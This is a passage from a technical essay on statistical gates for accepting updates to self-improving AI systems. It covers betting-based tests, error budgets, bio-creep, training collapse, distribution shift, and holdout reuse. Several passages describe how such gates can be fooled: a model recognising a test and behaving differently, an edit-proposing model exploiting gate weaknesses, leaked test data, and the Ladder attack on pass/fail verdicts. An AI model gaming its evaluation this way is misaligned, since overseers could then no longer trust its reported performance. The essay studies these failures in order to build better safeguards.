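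If the models are equally good, each changed answer is equally likely to be a win or a loss, and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The bet is fair, so $E$ has an average of 1 at every point. If the candidate is worse, the average is lower. A quantity with this property is an e-value. Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by luck:

$$\Pr(E \text{ ever reaches } 20) \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%.$$

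The reasoning is the same as for gamblers who each start with one coin, play only fair games and stop if they reach 20 coins. On average, at most one in 20 can get that far, because otherwise their winnings alone would push the average above the one coin each started with. This limit applies throughout the game, so the operator can stop at any time.

Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$ while $1.5^7 = 17.1$. Losses raise the requirement:

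| Losses | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents built from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The weights stayed fixed, and another model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt in each round. The gates used the same 40 school mathematics problems throughout a run. After each acceptance, the researcher measured the change in accuracy on 120 fresh problems and counted the acceptance as false if accuracy had not risen.

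In the main experiment, the prompt started with a harmful instruction, so removing it gave a large, known gain. Each figure comes from five runs with different random seeds.

| Model and rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, accept if higher | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion weights, PACE | 1.0 | none | 57 points |
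| 3 billion weights, accept if higher | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion weights, PACE | 1.0 | none | 74 points |

The simple rule clearly accepts many useless edits. The evidence for PACE's error rate is weaker, because PACE accepted only five edits per model. None of the five was a false acceptance, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 45% of acceptances being false. PACE's 20-point advantage on the larger model is also uncertain, since the simple rule's results varied widely between runs. An ordinary paired test of fixed size also accepted only the real improvement at both model sizes, so the experiment supports paired testing more than betting. PACE's extra benefit was early stopping, and it used about 18% fewer test problems than the simple rule.

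A second experiment had no planted improvement and let the agent answer with some randomness. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100% were false, and the smallest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE averaged 0.3 acceptances per run for each of the two smaller models, with a reported false rate of 33%. Over three runs, that is one acceptance per model, and if the 33% is an average over runs, both acceptances were false. This doesn't contradict the 5% guarantee, which applies to each candidate, not to each run or to the share of acceptances that are false.

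PACE's main weakness is that it misses small gains. If each of the 40 problems counts once, even a candidate with no losses needs eight wins to be accepted, a gain of 20 points. When the planted instruction did less harm, so that removing it raised the score by about 18 points, PACE captured an average of 14 of those points.

More questions don't always solve this, because the size of the bet matters too. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, evidence tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the changed answers. The candidate in the sample-size example wins 6% of questions and loses 4%, so it wins 60% of the changed answers. It would pass less than half the time even with unlimited questions. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, its evidence would reach 20 after about 150 changed answers on average, or about 1,500 questions. An operator therefore has to choose the bet before seeing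 the results, based on the smallest gain that matters.

The same method can test whether a candidate has retained its abilities, although ZayxShawn's experiments cover only improvement. After every question, including ties, the test multiplies $E$ by $1 + \lambda(X_i + m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\lambda$ the size of the bet. If the candidate is worse by $m$ or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so reaching 20 is again evidence that the candidate is not that much worse. With a 2-point margin, 10% of answers changing and $\lambda = 0.2$, an undamaged candidate needs about 1,500 questions on average to reach 20.

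### Many checks on one candidate

False rejections accumulate across checks, as they do across separate safety limits. If an update must pass ten independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of sound updates, about 40% of sound updates will be rejected, since $0.95^{10} = 0.60$. The total is usually smaller when the checks' errors are positively correlated, because the same sound updates tend to fail several checks at once.

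A false-rejection rate of 5% is already better than usual, since researchers commonly plan tests for 80% power, which means missing 20% of real effects. Take ten non-inferiority checks, each with a 2-point margin and 10% of answers changing:

| Power of each check | Questions per check | Undamaged candidate passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,550 | 11% |
| 95% | 2,710 | 60% |
| 99.5% | 4,450 | 95% |

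The operator can reduce false rejections by using more questions, widening the margins or combining related checks into one. Each check can keep its 5% risk of false acceptance, because a candidate that truly fails a condition can pass the gate only if the check for that condition wrongly passes it.

The opposite problem arises when success on any one of several tests is enough. If each test allows a 5% risk of a false positive, a candidate that has learned nothing has a 40% chance of a significant gain on at least one of ten independent tests. The operator therefore has to make each test stricter, for example by lowering the risk to 0.5%. When *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of several models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant.

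### When a gate helps on average

The right balance between false acceptances and false rejections depends on the candidates. Cheng and colleagues state the condition for a gate to improve the system on average. Let a share $\pi$ of candidates be beneficial, with an average gain of $G$, and let the rest cause an average loss of $L$. If the gate accepts beneficial candidates with probability $\alpha$ and harmful ones with probability $\beta$, the expected change is positive when

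$$\pi\alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L.$$

Suppose one candidate in five is 2 points better than the incumbent and the others are 2 points worse. The simple rule with 40 questions accepts 56% of the good candidates and 25% of the bad ones. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.56 × 2 = 0.22 points per candidate and the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.40, so the model gets worse on average. The rule would help only if more than about 31% of the candidates were improvements. The paired test with 1,540 questions accepts 80% of the good candidates and almost none of the bad ones, so the average gain is 0.32 points per candidate.

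A gate can satisfy this condition and still be too strict. Cheng and colleagues compared three gates over 27 sequences of 12 updates to their code-repair agent. One version of the agent used each new instruction only for the type of task that had produced it, and the other used it for every task. Cheng and colleagues counted an acceptance as harmful if the agent's next score on hidden tests fell.

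| Use of new instructions | Gate | Harmful / accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task | Strict, with confidence bounds | 0 / 63 | 0.848 |
| Same type of task | Higher average on visible tests, no drop on earlier tasks | 11 / 287 | 0.884 |
| Same type of task | Accept everything | 24 / 321 | 0.871 |
| All tasks | Strict, with confidence bounds | 6 / 12 | 0.785 |
| All tasks | Higher average on visible tests, no drop on earlier tasks | 71 / 151 | 0.744 |
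| All tasks | Accept everything | 168 / 324 | 0.696 |

Without any updates, the average score was 0.793. When an instruction could affect only its own type of task, most proposals helped, and the strict gate rejected too many of them. When instructions affected every task, about half the proposals the looser gates accepted were harmful, and the strict gate worked better. A consolidation step is more like the second case because the new weights serve every request, but the comparison is indirect because these agents learned by changing text rather than weights.

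Even there, the strict gate did no better than making no updates, and half the updates it accepted were harmful. The gate tested updates only on the current and earlier types of task, but the harm appeared on types the agent had not yet seen, so a larger sample of the same tasks would not have revealed it.

An additional check is worth running only if it rejects some of the harmful candidates that the first check accepts. If two checks each accept 10% of harmful candidates and their errors are independent, requiring candidates to pass both reduces the rate to 1%. If they accept the same harmful candidates, the rate stays at 10%. In 479 comparisons, Cheng and colleagues found that tests visible to the agent wrongly favoured 209 unsuccessful proposals, while a combination of private tests and checks on the relationships between a program's outputs wrongly favoured 12. The correlation between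 the two sets of errors was 0.164, which suggests that the two methods would complement each other.

Yet requiring both the visible and the private tests changed none of the decisions, because the visible tests had also favoured all 12 of the bad proposals that got past the private ones. The correlation was low only because the visible tests made so many other mistakes. In the full sequences, private tests plus a basic check for unsafe programs gave the same result as the complete gate in all 324 decisions. An operator should therefore judge a check's usefulness by counting the bad candidates that it alone rejects, rather than relying on its low correlation with other checks.

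### Rules fixed before the run

An operator who chooses the test, margin or sample size after seeing the scores can justify almost any decision. Verma recommends writing the promotion rules down before training starts and having software apply them. The rules come from a series of experiments that trained models with up to 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes every condition:

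| Measurement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Score on held-out questions | Beats the base model by more than the noise can explain |
| Size of the test | At least 500 questions, and more for small gains |
| Comparison | Both models run through the same evaluation script |
| Variation in training rewards | Has not collapsed to zero |
| Divergence from the reference model | Stays below a limit set from earlier stable runs; a higher value blocks promotion if the score has also risen |
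| Badly formatted answers or tool calls | At most about 5%, with prompts formatted as in training |
| Entropy of the model's outputs | A low value triggers further tests but does not block promotion by itself |

The last rule blocks a low-entropy model only if the training rewards have also stopped varying and the held-out score has not moved. Low entropy often accompanies a collapse in training, but Verma found runs in which entropy was low while held-out scores were still rising. A gate that used entropy alone would wrongly block models from those runs.

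Verma requires the same script because evaluation settings can reverse a result. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a trained model with 14 billion weights scored 16.7 points above its base model when it gave its most likely answer directly, but 23.6 points below with extended reasoning switched on. The same version of the search agent averaged 30.8% in one test and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and this gap is too large to attribute to sampling error. Verma does not resolve the discrepancy and bases no claim on either average.

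Developers also have to choose the measurement before they see the results. In one comparison of training methods, COMBO had the highest validation accuracy after 40 steps, while GSPO reached the highest training reward within a budget of 100 steps. COMBO had not completed all 100 steps. Someone who preferred either method could have picked the measurement that favoured it and still reported only correct numbers.

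The minimum of 500 questions is too low to detect a 2-point gain reliably. Even with paired scoring and only 10% of answers changing, a test of that size would detect the gain about 41% of the time, and it reaches 80% power only for gains of about 3.5 points. Verma's allowance for noise also applies to a different comparison from the one an update gate usually makes. It uses the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which has a standard deviation of about 5 points in these experiments. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point advantage takes about 99 runs of each method, and detecting a 5-point advantage takes 16.

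An operator needs repeated training runs to decide whether one training method is better than another. To decide whether a finished candidate should replace the incumbent, the operator needs enough test questions, because users will get that particular set of weights, not the method's average result. A model from a lucky training run is a good candidate if it keeps its advantage on questions that weren't used to choose it.

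## How small errors add up over many updates

A model can decline over many updates even if the gate makes the correct decision on each one. Suppose each update lowers general knowledge by 1 point, and the gate allows a loss of 2 points against the incumbent. Every candidate is within the margin, so 30 updates lower the score by 30 points with no false acceptances. With real tests, more precise measurement speeds up the decline because these candidates pass more often. In the earlier non-inferiority example, a test with 1,550 questions passes such a candidate about a third of the time, while one with 6,180 passes it 80% of the time. Over 30 candidates, the model would lose about 10 points under the smaller test and about 24 under the larger one.

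False acceptances also accumulate. A gate that tests 30 candidates with no real effect, each with a 5% risk of false acceptance, has a 79% chance of accepting at least one. An operator can limit tolerated losses by choosing which earlier version to compare with, and can limit false acceptances by dividing an error budget among the tests.

### Choosing the version to compare with

A limit of 2 points against the original model stops the decline at the third 1-point loss, but only while the original is still the best version. Suppose a model starts at 70 and improves to 80, and every later candidate is 1 point worse than the incumbent. If the gate measures perfectly and allows a loss of 2 points, the outcome depends on the reference:

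| Reference version | First candidate rejected | Lowest score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | None | No limit |
| Original model (70) | The 13th | 68 |
| Best version so far (80) | The 3rd | 78 |

The best version so far is the safest reference, but the operator has to identify it from noisy scores. The highest recorded score is probably a little too high by chance, so the operator should retest that version alongside the candidate rather than rely on the old score. Versions that are many updates apart also differ in their answers to more questions, so comparing them requires a larger test.

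### Bio-creep in medical software

In drug trials, statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last approved one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to software that keeps learning after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a plan agreed in advance, but had not specified the rule for accepting them. In December 2020 it began a joint project with Feng on such rules, according to its *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

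Feng and colleagues simulated programs that diagnose a disease. They scored each program on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one score and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the incumbent on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, with the declining score alternating between updates. Each update was acceptable alone, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In another simulation, candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end, over 50 runs.

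| Approval rule | Steady decline, 200 steps | Rise, then decline and recovery, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Accept everything | Useless model | 71.2 |
| Test against the incumbent | 71.7 | 80.1 |
| Test against the original | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Limit on the number of bad approvals | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Limit on the ratio of bad approvals | 78.0 | 79.9 |

Testing against the incumbent failed in the first simulation but worked well in the second, where testing against the original failed. Once the model in the second simulation had improved by about 10 points, a candidate could lose most of that gain and still beat the original, and the rule approved about 43 models per run. Testing against the incumbent probably worked because both scores rose and fell together, so a declining candidate could not show the required gain on either.

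The last two rules in the table worked in both simulations because they compare each candidate with every model approved so far. They start with the oldest and stop at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full risk assigned to that candidate, because a bad candidate is approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail.

One rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Another rule limits the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks, which are approved models that have also proved better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark increases the manufacturer's allowance. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between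 two equally good models.

These rules are slow to accept good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the same kind of model on more and more data, so most updates helped. Accepting everything gave an average score of 92.5 over the run, compared with 84.2 for the rule that limits the number of bad approvals. Both ended at about 95, because the rule eventually accepted a candidate whose improvement was large enough to prove.

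### A limit on any false acceptance

A stricter approach limits the chance of even one false acceptance over the whole run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate of this kind, called SGM. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test, and counts an acceptance as false if the candidate is no better than the incumbent.

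Their theorem has two main conditions: the operator must set each test's permitted risk of a false acceptance before seeing its results, and the test must stay within that risk whatever happened in earlier rounds. If the risks add up to at most $\delta$, the chance of ever making a false acceptance is also at most $\delta$. The tests don't have to be independent, because the chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the measure of quality also stays the same, the probability that the incumbent's true score never falls during the run is at least $1-\delta$.

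An operator who doesn't know how many updates there will be needs risks that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One schedule gives test $k$ a risk of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The terms cancel in the sum, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. With $\delta$ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. If the operator knows there will be 30 tests, each can instead get an equal share of 0.17%. A test uses up its share even if it rejects the candidate or a crash interrupts it. Otherwise an operator could get uncounted retries by restarting the software.

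The main experiment with known true scores uses a small numerical program, not a language model. The program estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into slices, and each update changes the number of slices. The program's score is the share of 36 problems it solves to within 0.001. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds for each rule. Every rule that accepted updates first screened each candidate with eight comparisons.

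| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM's shrinking risks | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM used about 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone and raised the final score by less than 2 points. A test at a constant 5% did as well as SGM, so the experiment supports testing candidates properly but gives no evidence for a shared budget. With a stricter accuracy requirement of 0.0001, screening alone also made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM.

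Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a model whose weights change by training an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. In each round they trained three copies of the incumbent with different learning rates, chose the one that did best on development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first candidate corrected the incumbent's errors on 3,941 draws and made new errors on 954. This gain of 11.9 points easily passed the 2.5% test. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it corrected errors on only 401 draws and made new ones on 405, so the gate rejected it.

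A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The accepted model scored 77.35%, up from 65.36%, and the rejected one scored 77.39%, classifying only five more images correctly than the accepted model. Each comparison took about 32 seconds of computation, while training took about four hours. But two decisions are too few to establish an error rate, and a constant 5% test would have made the same choices. Wu and colleagues stopped counting several acceptances from older experiments as certified because the plotted confidence bounds did not support them.

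### The loss of power

As the permitted risk shrinks, each candidate needs stronger evidence. With PACE's bets of 1.5 to 0.5, eight straight wins are enough to accept a candidate at a constant 5% risk. Under SGM's schedule, the first candidate would need ten and the tenth would need 19.

Wu and colleagues calculated how this affects power for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons per test. The table gives their results, and also the number of questions needed for 80% power in the earlier example of a 2-point gain with 10% of answers changing.

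| Test | Permitted risk | Power of SGM's test | Highest possible power | Questions for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at a constant risk | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% | 1,540 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% | 1,950 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% | 2,610 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% | 4,310 |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5,860 |

Part of the problem is that this bet is too large for gains of this size, but even the best possible test with 512 comparisons would miss most such improvements by the second update. The required number of questions, shown in the last column, grows slowly. An operator can keep the power at 80% with about 4,300 questions for the tenth test and nearly 6,000 for the fortieth. With a fixed test suite, the operator would gradually stop accepting anything except very large improvements.

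Feng and colleagues had already described this decline in power, and Wu and colleagues prove a form of it. If the tests share a finite budget of this kind and the evidence from any one test can only be so strong, the gate will eventually and permanently stop accepting updates. The proof gives no useful estimate of when this will happen. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between. A new budget after each review would restore the power, but the guarantee would then cover only the period between reviews.

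A run can also stall because there are no good updates to accept. Wu and colleagues report that *Safe Harness Self-Evolution* (Cai and colleagues, September 2026) analyses this case separately from the one where good updates exist but can't be certified. The distinction matters because a larger test suite fixes only the certification problem.

### A limit on the share of bad updates

An operator may be willing to accept a few bad updates if most of the accepted updates are good. Limiting each test's false-positive rate to 5% doesn't ensure this, because the share of accepted updates that are bad also depends on the candidates. If two of 100 candidates are improvements and 98 have no effect, a gate with 80% power accepts an average of 1.6 improvements and up to 4.9 useless updates, so up to about three-quarters of the updates it accepts are useless.

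In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) use a gate called TRUST to directly limit the expected share of accepted updates that are bad to at most a budget $q$, set at 30%. TRUST counts an update as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a margin, which is 10 points in the main experiments.

Let $B_t$ be the budget left before round $t$, $R_{t-1}$ the number of updates accepted so far, and $\rho_t$ the fraction of the remaining budget that the gate spends in this round. The permitted risk and the new balance are

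$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1}+1), \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{R_{t-1}+1},$$

with a fixed maximum for $\alpha_t$. If the gate spreads its 30% evenly over 30 rounds, each round costs 1%. Before any acceptances, that pays for a test at 1% risk. After four acceptances, it pays for one at 5%, because one bad update among five is a smaller share than one bad update out of one. TRUST therefore relaxes its tests as updates accumulate, while SGM tightens them.

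A language model reads the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, and assigns more of the budget to promising candidates. It can be wrong about a candidate without breaking the guarantee, because it sets the risk before the test begins. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues removed the language model, the final score was only slightly lower, at 43.8% instead of 44.9%, and each figure had a standard error of more than 1 point.

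TRUST also corrects for reused test questions. Each round draws a random sample from the same pool, and earlier results may have influenced the new candidate, which inflates its score on those questions. Before each draw, the gate calculates the probability $\zeta$ that the next question has already been used, and tightens the required score difference by $2\beta\zeta$. With $\beta$ = 0.01 and every question in the pool already used, the gate needs evidence that the candidate is less than 8 points worse, instead of less than 10. The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates scores by no more than this correction allows, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating $\beta$ from data.

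The experiments tested the gates on agents that edit their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the model's weights stay fixed. The tasks were HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), DROP (reading) and APPS (programming). Each gate ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds on two models. The table averages results over the six combinations of task and model.

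| Gate | Gain in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improvements accepted | Largest fall from a peak, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if higher | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM, version with more acceptances | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

Accepting every candidate with a higher score led to many useless updates, although the final gain was only about 1 point below TRUST's. Two versions of SGM accepted a total of three updates across all their runs. TRUST did better than PACE in every combination, but by an average of only 2.4 points and with slightly more false acceptances.

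The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error budget, because SGM and PACE require evidence that a candidate is better, while TRUST requires evidence only that it is less than 10 points worse, which is much easier to meet. TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. It would allow three of every ten accepted updates to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit smaller losses, so a series of 9-point declines would satisfy it. The low error rate in the experiments must therefore come partly from the candidates or from the strictness of the tests at these sample sizes.

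TRUST also relaxes the next test after every accepted update, even one that changes nothing. Feng and colleagues avoided this rule because harmless changes can inflate the number of approvals. An operator could adapt TRUST to count only updates shown to be better than the model they replaced, but this would reduce its statistical power somewhat.

### Whether to limit risk per decision or per run

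PACE's 5% risk guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so the total risk grows with the number of candidates. The best reason to tolerate this is that a good improvement test rarely accepts a candidate that does real damage. In the earlier example with 1,540 questions, a candidate with no effect passes 5% of the time, but one that is truly 1 point worse passes only about 0.2% of the time. Across 30 candidates that are each 1 point worse, the chance of accepting at least one is about 6%. The simple rule with 40 questions accepts a quarter of the candidates that are 2 points worse, so the model would lose about 15 points over 30 of them.

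Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated candidates with gains, losses and no effect. Over 40 rounds, a constant 5% test made at least one false acceptance in 3.4 to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15 to 0.20% for SGM. Nearly all the difference came from candidates with no effect, and at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful update under the constant test. SGM ended with lower scores than the constant test in all four settings. It accepted an average of 5.0 improvements per run, compared with 5.4 for the constant test, when the larger gains were 25 points, and 0.3 compared with 1.3 when they were 10 points.

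The constant test's total error rate was low partly because the test was strict. With the paper's settings, about four candidates with no effect should have reached the test in each run. If the test had accepted each of them 5% of the time, about 17% of runs would have had a false acceptance. An operator with a less conservative test, or with more useless candidates, could not count on such a low error rate.

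Wu and colleagues argue for a shared budget on the grounds that an accepted update changes everything that follows. An operator can restore an old checkpoint, but can't recover the computing time already spent or the better updates that a different version might have produced. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to missed improvements, which were more common under the shared budget in their own experiments.

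For ordinary capability gains, controlling each decision and comparing with the best earlier version seems better, because a false acceptance usually does little harm and the comparison reveals accumulated losses. For a safety check, a total budget makes more sense, because a false acceptance means by definition that the model has exceeded the permitted loss, and later capability gains don't repair that. The operator should then plan for test suites that grow with the number of updates.

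### When gains turn into a collapse

Error budgets suit a run in which each update has a small chance of doing harm, but some runs improve for a while and then reverse abruptly. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on competitive programming problems. The training method, REINFORCE, makes an answer more likely if it passes the problem's tests. In one run, the larger model's first-attempt solve rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. All the problems came from the same collection, so a change of task did not cause the collapse. Lin attributes it to the model narrowing its answers to patterns that had earned rewards.

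That was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared across several random seeds when Lin divided training into ten rounds of 20 steps. The decline typically began around step 17. A gate that tests the model only after step 20 can reject the damaged version, but restoring the incumbent also discards the improvement the model had made a few steps earlier.

Lin compared three ways of preventing the losses. CARE keeps a record of earlier rounds and selects what to carry forward after each round. Early stopping saves the best checkpoint within a round, starts the next round from it, and shortens that next round to three steps past the point of the last peak. GRPO changes the training method by scoring each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The table gives the average share of problems solved after ten rounds.

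| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | – | 20.7% |
| GRPO with CARE | – | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

For the larger model, checking during a round helped more than deciding after it. GRPO preserved more of the gains between rounds, but the model still fell about 17 points from its peak within a round, as it did with REINFORCE. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs, but the third collapsed in its last round, which lowered the average. Each method had only three to five runs, so it is uncertain whether early stopping or GRPO works better.

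These results favour short consolidation steps with several saved checkpoints in each. They also show why an operator should keep a fixed reference. If the ten-round runs started from about the same 25% as the single long run, every method ended below the original 7-billion-weight model on average, and comparing against that model would have revealed the drop.

### Updates that change their own test data

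All these guarantees assume that the test questions represent the model's work throughout the run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* states this assumption explicitly, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up to the work on bio-creep, points out that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of candidate and incumbent changed over time. Under the rule that limits the number of bad approvals, the final model scored 63, while the original model would have scored 77.

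An update can change what users ask the model. Suppose a model becomes worse at tax questions, and users stop asking them. If the operator draws the next test from recent conversations, the test will contain fewer tax questions, and the model's score may rise because it got worse at them. A frozen test suite would still include tax questions, but it would not cover new kinds of questions that users begin to ask because the model has improved elsewhere.

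Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to correct for this in a system that edits an agent's prompts, tools and step limits around a frozen language model. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates $L$, a lower confidence bound on the average gain. It accepts the edit if

$$L - \varepsilon W \ge -m,$$

where $m$ is the margin and $W$ is the distance between the two versions' scores, meaning the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other. The number $\varepsilon$ represents how strongly a change in the agent alters the data it will encounter. The greater the expected shift, the more evidence an edit needs. The gate also divides a fixed error budget among the edits with a schedule based on SGM's.

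Sengupta takes each of these components from published work, but does not prove that the error guarantee still holds when they operate together in this loop. The correction requires a known upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and the system has no proven way to find one. Measuring $W$ on the same tasks also shows only how differently the two versions perform on them, which may be a poor guide to how the tasks will change after release. The language model proposing the edits can also learn from earlier decisions and exploit weaknesses in the gate.

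The gate may still work without the proof. Earlier theory, which Sengupta cites, shows that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model if each update changes the data only slightly and the training problem is mathematically well behaved. It is unknown whether a self-editing agent meets those conditions. Sengupta's experiments don't help answer this, because the live programming runs omitted this gate to save time.

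## When updates are fitted to the gate's tests

Error budgets and confidence bounds assume that the gate's questions had no influence on the candidate. Over a long run, this assumption can fail in four ways:

- Test questions enter the training data, and the model passes by recalling the answers.
- Earlier verdicts guide the search for updates, which then keeps whatever happens to suit these questions.
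- Developers change a margin, a metric or a scoring rule after seeing the results.
- The model recognises a test and behaves differently in it than in ordinary use.

Training on copied test questions and using the gate's past verdicts to search for updates that pass both make a pass weaker evidence of how well the model will serve users, but they need different remedies. For example, removing copied questions from the training data doesn't prevent a search guided by past verdicts.

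Leaks are a particular danger for a model that learns from its own experience, because running a test creates logs that contain the test questions. If the operator doesn't exclude those logs, the next consolidation step trains on them. Filters usually catch only close copies. In Schröder's experiments on predicting what programs print, the filter ignored comments and spacing and removed any test program that matched a training program, but it kept programs that differed only in their input values.

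### How a pass or fail verdict leaks information

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random answer sheets and learns only whether each one passed. About half pass by luck, with an average score of about 51.3%. The person then makes a new sheet by taking the majority answer to each question from the passing sheets. This sheet scores about 57% on this test, more than four standard errors above chance, but about 50% on any other.

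This is a small version of an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder*. With $k$ random submissions and $n$ questions, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. A developer can cause a milder form of this effect by accident, because every training run changes some answers at random, and a gate that accepts the higher scorer keeps the runs whose random changes happen to raise the score on its questions.

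Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with a common way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets but did no better than guessing on fresh data. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had used that set to choose the attributes.

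### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets a developer consult the held-out set many times while revealing very little about it:

1. Choose a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, which is the number of times the held-out set may correct the developer. Add random noise to $T$.
2. When the developer asks about a quantity, such as a candidate's accuracy, calculate it on both the training set and the held-out set.
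3. If the two results differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise, report the training result.
4. If they differ by more, report the held-out result with noise added, reduce $B$ by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

With a threshold of 4 points and the noise ignored, Thresholdout returns 70% for a candidate that scores 70% in training and 68% on the held-out set, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a candidate scores 80% in training and 69% on the held-out set, Thresholdout returns a score near 69% and uses up one unit of the budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers made 20 attributes truly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

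A language model may have nearly memorized its training examples, so its training score would differ from the held-out score every time and the budget would soon run out. An operator would need to compare the held-out score with the score on a separate development set instead, which the theory allows.

In theory, the number of queries a developer can safely make grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of the answers reveal overfitting. But the constants are so large that the theorem requires about 55 million held-out items for 100 queries, a budget of ten corrections, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiments used much less noise. An operator with a few thousand held-out items could adopt the procedure as a sensible precaution, but would not get its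 guarantee.

They also propose a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and limits how often it may report a failed check. This limit reduces how much the answers can reveal, because 32 verdicts can form about 4.3 billion sequences, but only 529 of those contain two or fewer failures. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also releases only yes-or-no answers.

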